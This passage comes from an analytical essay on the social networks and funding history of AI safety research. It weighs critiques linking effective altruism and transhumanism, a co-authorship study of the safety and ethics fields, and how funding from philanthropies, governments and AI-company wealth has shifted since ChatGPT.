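- Beckstead co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, while he was also writing about existential risk. In February 2012 he was one of four people who launched CEA.

Several of the best-known connectors therefore had these ties earlier than their job titles suggest. The roster of nine careers listed Beckstead at FHI and Open Philanthropy, but he had also helped found CEA. It listed Matheny only as an FHI researcher, but he had also given Ord the comparison of charities that made effective altruism famous. At Oxford, the same few people developed both the concern about extinction and the campaign for better charity, so nobody needed to carry the idea from one to the other.

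Gleiberman's description of effective altruism as a tightly coordinated and hierarchical movement poorly fits the part of the movement that had the money. Three months after CEA's launch, Karnofsky, who would later direct most of the movement's spending, published his critique of the Singularity Institute, the organisation at the centre of the supposed plan.

Gleiberman's choice of sources also favours her conclusion. She gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, who are most likely to agree with one another. She avoided interviews because CEA coaches members on how to talk to outsiders, and she expected them to be less candid in interviews than in their forum posts. That was reasonable, but it leaves her inferring private strategy from public text. A founder who talked about malaria on television and extinction on a forum may have been hiding something, or may just have talked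 to each audience about what interested it. Gleiberman accepts that the people involved sincerely believed they were doing good.

A companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman thinks that transhumanists wanted respectability in the early 2000s, so they stopped promising wonders and began to warn of dangers, while still wanting the same technologies. Her evidence includes a page from 2002 on which the Singularity Institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" The institute meant that building a superintelligence would cure disease and end poverty faster than any ordinary charity could. It was already appealing to donors on the basis of results per dollar five years before GiveWell opened.

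Gleiberman also cites a 2002 strategy paper in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his allies to stress safety and fairness if they wanted public support. But Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* the year before, so his concern with a machine's goals didn't come from Hughes's advice. Gleiberman also argues that admitting a technology's dangers can be a way to protect it from attack. That's true, but if both praise and warnings count as promotion, it's hard to see what a transhumanist could have said in 2005 that would have counted against her theory. People's actions are better evidence, and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI supports her theory.

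Taillandier has written histories of the same ideas and finds more change in them. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), she identifies three conceptions of the future in mostly American writing since the 1960s on freezing the dead, nanotechnology and superintelligence. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, she distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions, which range from revolutionary change to protecting civilisation against existential risk. According to *Cosmos-politanism*, a history of transhumanist political thought since the interwar years, some transhumanists wanted a Marxist world state and others wanted a market with no state. If transhumanists disagreed that much, knowing someone was one in 2003 tells us little about which research they would have funded in 2016.

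### Who writes papers with whom

None of these scholars measured how closed the community is. The nearest attempt is a study by Campos and Schiff of AI safety's relations with AI ethics, the field that deals with harms such as biased hiring software. They regard ethics researchers as AI safety's natural allies, and think the two groups came into conflict over attention and funding. Their example is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Some ethics researchers asked why he had been silent when Google forced out Timnit Gebru over a paper on the problems of large language models.

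In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers that only touched on either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They scored each paper by how many of its matching terms came from the safety list, and each author by their papers. Authors who had used terms from only one list were "pure" safety or ethics authors, and those who had used terms from both were mixed.

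Roytburg and Miller then dropped everyone with a single paper, because so many people with so few ties would have swamped the results. This removed 78% of the authors and raised the share who were mixed, meaning they had used both vocabularies, from 18% to 51%.

They still found that 83.1% of ties between co-authors stayed inside one field. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The total is higher than either part because a tie between the fields counts once in the total but against each field separately. For every 100 ties between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83%, stayed inside one field. If the fields were equal in size and people picked co-authors at random, the total would be about 50%.

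Part of the gap comes from the method, because the same papers determine an author's label and create the author's ties. A pure safety author can't have written a paper with a pure ethics author, since that paper would have to use only safety terms and only ethics terms. Every tie across the divide must therefore involve a mixed author, and Roytburg and Miller presumably counted mixed authors on the side they leaned towards. Two people who wrote all their papers together always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling removes this built-in similarity along with any real preference for co-authors on the same side, so the test can't separate the two. It would be fairer to label people by what they had written before they began to work together.

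They also asked how many people connect the two fields. One can find the shortest chain of co-authors linking any two authors, then see who appears in the chains between safety and ethics.

| Measure | Real network | Same network with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains between the fields that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
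| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

One per cent of the authors is about 46 people. Most of the effect would appear in any network of this shape, so it is not strong evidence that these people are the "few dozen" of the network view. If the labels were assigned at random, the same 46 people would still carry 52.9% of the chains, because they have the most co-authors. Roytburg and Miller describe the links as fragile because they weaken quickly once the busiest authors are removed, but the links weaken about as quickly when the labels are shuffled.

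The last row of the table is better evidence of a gap, but the ethics researchers were also scattered among themselves. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. A typical ethics researcher was slightly closer to a typical safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

Roytburg and Miller studied a different group from the circle of 2007 to 2017. Their list of safety terms includes "jailbreaking", "interpretability" and "distributional shift", so their data cover thousands of computer scientists who may never have read LessWrong. They left out preprints, and their data hardly include the researchers whom critics call insular, who talk mainly to one another on forums and publish little at conferences. Their study begins in 2020, after Open Philanthropy had funded AI safety for five years, so some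 co-authors may have met because of its grants.

### Dated ties and dated grants

None of these scholars compared people's ties with the grants they got. The closest analysis, *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, posted on LessWrong, compares funding with research by topic and finds that the two have almost never arrived together. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model, received about 37 times the research attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Money for work on AI governance came before most of the publications did. Interpretability may look underfunded partly because AI companies pay their own staff to do it. A comparison between topics can't test the claim about bridging people, which would require comparing applicants.

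A study of that kind would need two lists with dates. The first would record jobs, board seats, joint papers and any shared houses that people have disclosed. Issa Rice's AI Watch and the archived web pages that Gleiberman used could supply much of this list. The second would record every application for AI safety money, with the date, the sum and who decided on it. A tie would count only if it was older than the application, since people also meet through grants.

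To tell whether ties to the network helped applicants win funding, researchers need to know who was rejected as well as who won. In the 2015 competition that Musk paid for, nearly 300 people applied and 37 won, eight of whom had a clear earlier tie to the network. If 30 of 300 applicants had such a tie, 27% of them succeeded, compared with 11% of the others, which would suggest that ties helped. If 75 had one, the same eight winners would be only 11% of the applicants with ties, compared with a 13% success rate for the others, and the apparent advantage would disappear.

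Job moves would provide another test. Dewey joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, and one could ask whether his former colleagues did better afterwards. Comparing them with other applicants would avoid crediting him with growth that would have happened anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose a funder accepts 10% of applications from a grantmaker's acquaintances and 10% from everyone else before he arrives, then 30% and 20% afterwards. The acceptance rate rose by ten points for everyone, so only the other ten points of his acquaintances' increase could be due to knowing him.

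Even a clear advantage for acquaintances could have two explanations. A grantmaker may lower the bar for a friend, or he may know from working with her that she is better than her application suggests. Researchers usually separate these by comparing how the projects turned out. If the friends' projects did worse than the strangers', the bar was probably lower. AI safety has no agreed measure of how a project turned out, so researchers would have to ask experts outside the circle to reread the old proposals with the names removed. In such a small field, the experts might recognise the applicants anyway.

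Open Philanthropy also made so few AI safety grants before 2018 that one or two decisions could reverse the result of an analysis. The 2015 competition is probably the only early case large enough to study, and doing so would require the names of the 260 or so applicants who lost.

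## What happened to the funding after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and AI soon became front-page news and a subject for governments. The years since are a useful test of the rival explanations. If progress in AI drives the funding, rich people with no link to the early circle should have started funding safety work in large numbers. If personal connections matter more, the donors of 2016 should still lead, and most newcomers should have arrived through people those donors already knew.

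### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly a large new donor. He opened the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 and chose Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy to run it. MacAskill, who had introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism years earlier, advised the fund, so people already in the network were choosing the grants. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, nineteen days before ChatGPT's release. Beckstead and his colleagues resigned, and some grantees later had to return money.

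The LessWrong analysis that compared funding with research by topic counts $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from this fund between February and August 2022, and puts the full amount at about $32 million. More than a third of the named money went to Redwood Research, a Berkeley laboratory that Open Philanthropy was already funding. By September the fund had committed roughly $160 million to all its causes, including pandemics. The analysis calls that amount a "launch pledge" and contrasts it with the $18.7 million, as if the difference were money promised to AI safety and never paid. At its launch the fund had said it hoped to give at least $100 million that year.

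### Did governments overtake the philanthropists?

The same analysis uses a hand-built table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including 79 grants worth $763.6 million. It concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when Britain and then other countries set up institutes to study AI safety. If that is right, it would be strong evidence for the progress explanation, since ministers could notice ChatGPT without knowing anyone in effective altruism.

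The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the grants platform Manifund's guide for people seeking funding, gives a different impression. Its July edition said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders. The November edition lists $324.3 million in 2025 grants from one fund at Coefficient Giving, while the event table has only about $335 million from all funders worldwide for the two and a half years from January 2024.

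Most of the gap exists because the event table omits most private grants and counts the announced budgets of government institutes as grants.

| Item | In the event table | In other records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 79, to mid-2026 | Over 4,500 in Manifund's database Trace, by August 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy's AI giving in 2024 | About $28 million, technical safety only | $168 million, including security and field-building (Coefficient Giving) |
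| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $24 million | $41 million (Manifund) |
| British AI institute | $159 million | A £100 million programme budget, plus a pooled fund of over £27 million with private backers |

The table's omissions are large. *Announcing Trace* (2026) put the database's total at $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders. But Manifund warns that software assigns most of Trace's cause labels and that some totals are "best guesses". These guesses can be very rough. For example, Trace credits one fund with $47 million but itemises only 9% of it. Even so, Trace has over 4,500 grants, so a table with 79 can't show who gave most.

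The event table's $159 million for the British government includes the £100 million budget for its AI taskforce, much of which would go on the taskforce's own staff and testing. The rest is the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the British government's total includes some private money.

Government entries in the table add up to about $339 million. The table lists four of them as stated programme budgets rather than money paid out: Britain's £100 million, £59 million for a programme at ARIA (a British research agency), and the Canadian and Australian institutes. At the table's exchange rates, those four total $255 million, or three-quarters of the government sum. Canada's budget covers five years and Australia's covers four, so their annual amounts are smaller.

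The claim about 2023 is true only for announced funding. Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million), while Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million. But the British institute's budget is about £50 million (about $62 million) a year, less than those two funders gave together. In 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million, far more than the table's $339 million total for all governments over the whole period, which includes multi-year budgets.

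Governments, however, soon began funding AI safety. Britain announced its taskforce within five months of ChatGPT's release. Nothing in the earlier history suggests that it would have done so in 2016, so the technology was probably the main reason for this money. Some of the staff then came from the circle. David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's £59 million programme, had been a researcher at FHI, and Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

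Staff also move from the government institutes to organisations funded by philanthropists. Alexander Berger said in a Semafor interview (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that the institutes had struggled to keep their people. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist at the British institute. Philanthropists are therefore competing with the institutes for the same people.

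Private investors also put about $268 million of venture capital into safety companies, according to the event table, which is counted separately from grants. Two-thirds of it went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which sell businesses protection for their AI software. Their investors were responding to progress in AI, but not mainly to the fear of losing control of a superintelligent machine.

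### Who pays in 2026

Manifund's estimates for the year cover private giving more fully. They mix published totals with targets and guesses, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Funding AI safety before ChatGPT? | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Yes | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | No | $0 | $250 million |
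| Longview Philanthropy | Yes | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Yes | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | No | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | No | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | No | $10 million | $20 million |
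| Four smaller funders | One of the four | About $7 million | About $33 million |

Organisations that were in the field before ChatGPT account for about 95% of the 2025 total. This figure is a little too high because Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. For 2026, the older organisations' share falls to 74%. New funders have arrived, but more than three years after ChatGPT, and one foundation that owns part of OpenAI provides over half of their money.

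The old funders also grew very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its AI commitments at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund's table gives a higher figure for 2025, $409 million, because it includes a second fund whose grants go to catastrophic risks more broadly.

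Coefficient Giving says it sped up its grantmaking because AI was advancing faster. It cites rapid gains in what AI can do, the rise of programs that write code on their own, and the revenue growth of AI companies, which suggested it had less time to act. So AI progress greatly affected how much this established donor gave, though it attracted few other donors before 2026.

Coefficient Giving's public grants database lags well behind this. On 1 November it showed $240.6 million in 2026 grants from the main AI fund, but it did not include the $160 million for Resolution or the more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The database therefore understated the dominant funder's grants, though by less than the event table does.

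An organisation's age is also a poor guide to its independence. Longview, founded in 2018, mainly advises other rich donors. It once said it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, but it has since taken that page down. Although Longview predates ChatGPT, some of the money it moves presumably comes from people who became interested in AI safety after ChatGPT's release. The Swiss non-profit Macroscopic, formerly Polaris Ventures, is easier to classify because it has been giving since 2019 and finds most of its grants itself.

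Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz fund AI safety through several channels that would look like separate sources in a list of organisations. Lightcone Commons opened in 2026, and its announced funders included both men and the Long-Term Future Fund, which began at CEA in 2017. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn started in 2019, took on a second funder, Moskovitz, for the first time in 2026. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of its main round and Moskovitz $29 million.

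Astralis is closer to the kind of new funder that the progress explanation predicts. It pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant. The German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026, and his foundation had been making grants since 2023. Neither Astralis nor Beckers has an obvious tie to the 2012 circle.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, resembles Gates in 2015, with a software fortune and professional staff. It gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, about a fortieth of what Coefficient Giving gave. It also has a tie to the network, since the advisory board of its AI safety programme includes Ajeya Cotra, who worked for years at Open Philanthropy.

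### Fortunes made from AI

The OpenAI Foundation, the largest newcomer, is a non-profit whose money comes from its large stake in OpenAI, and so directly from progress in AI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its work on "AI resilience", which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in this area. By November it had not published a list of them, so outsiders can't tell how much is for AI safety in the narrower sense. Manifund's $250 million is an estimate.

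Open Philanthropy was an early supporter of OpenAI, but the foundation did not come from the circle. It has hired people from existing funders, though. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, joined in July, and Jacob Trefethen, who came from Coefficient Giving, now leads the foundation's work on using AI against disease. Berger told Smith that the foundation and Coefficient Giving compare notes.

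Anthropic could soon matter far more. It went public in November 2026, valued at $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is 16 times the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has ever given to all causes. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares.

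Little of this has reached charities yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and such pledges are not usually binding. Historians of philanthropy warn that few technology fortunes have been given away in full. The share price could also fall. Many of these donors care about global health or animals, so the totals don't show how much AI safety will get. Berger estimated that the expected offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI might add about $40 billion a year to American giving. If AI safety got 5% of that, a share chosen only for illustration, it would receive $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

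The donors' connections are easier to trace. Dario Amodei was advising Karnofsky on science in 2013, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo found that philanthropies were already courting AI researchers with ties to effective altruism.

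If those employees take advice on their giving, it will most likely come from the established advisers. Transformer named its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, along with Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project, as well placed to receive the money. According to Manifund, however, Astralis now refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

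Donations from Anthropic's staff raise a conflict of interest that didn't exist when the money came from Facebook shares. Karnofsky led work on a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims. He has pointed out that his colleagues could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do those reviews. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, won't take money from AI companies or their executives, but Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, accepts money from the companies.

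Coefficient Giving has tried to limit its own conflicts of interest. In October 2026 it said that when it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it and Good Ventures will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient Giving doesn't profit from companies affected by the policies it funds. This doesn't address conflicts that arise from its staff's friendships or from a donor whose fortune consists of Anthropic shares.

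### Who on the roster still directs money

Of the nine well-connected people counted earlier, Tallinn and Luke Muehlhauser clearly still direct large sums, Tallinn as a donor and Muehlhauser as the leader of Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and international policy. Muehlhauser recently co-recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI. He used to run Coefficient Giving's American AI policy grants too, but it has handed those to Caleb Watney, whom Muehlhauser helped recruit.

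The rest have moved on or lost that role. Beckstead stopped running a large fund when FTX collapsed. Christiano went into research and then government. Matheny and Toner went to organisations that receive grants, though Matheny could decide how to spend some of RAND's discretionary money. Dewey, Ord and Shulman have no publicly known role in approving grants at the big funders today, though they may advise them privately.

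Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whom the strict rule excluded, are now among the fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons, which expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. Yudkowsky, whose institute was trying in 2011 to persuade Karnofsky that it deserved a small donation, now helps advise Moskovitz and others on where to give.

Most of the people who now choose grants are not on the roster. Manifund counts 43 staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, excluding operations staff. At $1 billion a year, that is about $23 million per person. In 2016 Karnofsky, Beckstead and Dewey handled about $11 million between them. A recruitment post from the AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, said a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. A recruitment post has reason to stress the job's importance, but the $23 million average makes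 the figure plausible.

Grant decisions also need fewer people than before. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now requires active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after first speaking to him. In 2016, Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI before Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000. "A few dozen people" is about right for the number who choose most AI safety grants now, though it was too high for the number who moved between organisations before 2017.

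### What the later record implies about 2012 to 2016

The slow arrival of new donors supports the network view most strongly on the question of what would have happened without the network. ChatGPT brought in few independent philanthropists in three years, so AlphaGo's victory in 2016, a much smaller public event, would be unlikely to have brought in many. Without advisers who already took AI risk seriously, large private grants for AI safety would probably have come years later than 2016.

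But Open Philanthropy's success might explain some of the delay. A donor who looks for neglected problems could reasonably decide that one of the richest couples in America had AI safety covered. Karnofsky had the same worry about Musk's gift in 2015. If others stayed away for that reason, their absence after 2022 doesn't show that they would have stayed away from a field that nobody was funding. The FTX scandal may also have put off donors who associated AI safety with effective altruism.

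The old donors' lead doesn't show how much influence came from the network and how much from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, because most of the money came from the couple both before and after 2022. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, out of more than $1 billion for all causes. The organisation told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors in recent years for global health and wellbeing, so little of the outside money seems to have gone to AI.

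A long commitment also doesn't show how it began. Someone who read *Superintelligence* alone in 2014 and was convinced would probably still be giving in 2026, and so would someone whose friends talked him into it. Once a foundation has hired staff for a cause and learned who works on it, it has good reasons to continue, regardless of what first persuaded it. The documents from 2012 to 2016 are much better evidence of why Karnofsky changed his mind than the size of the budget a decade later.

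Early funding choices can affect later ones even if the original funders no longer have influence. In 2023 four people with small budgets from Manifund, including the former MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger, gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which got the $160 million. Manifund was raising money for the same programme when it gave this account, and it chose successes to highlight. But a large funder can only choose among groups that exist, and someone had to pay for them when they were small. The same must have been true in 2016, when Open Philanthropy could fund MIRI partly because Thiel, Tallinn and others had kept it going.

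The old donors' lead is also partly due to the fraud at FTX. If FTX had been sound and Bankman-Fried had kept giving, he might have been the field's largest donor in 2026, despite having no fortune in 2016. That would have been evidence against the idea that the old donors keep control, but not against the influence of the people around them, because he had already put Beckstead in charge of the money.
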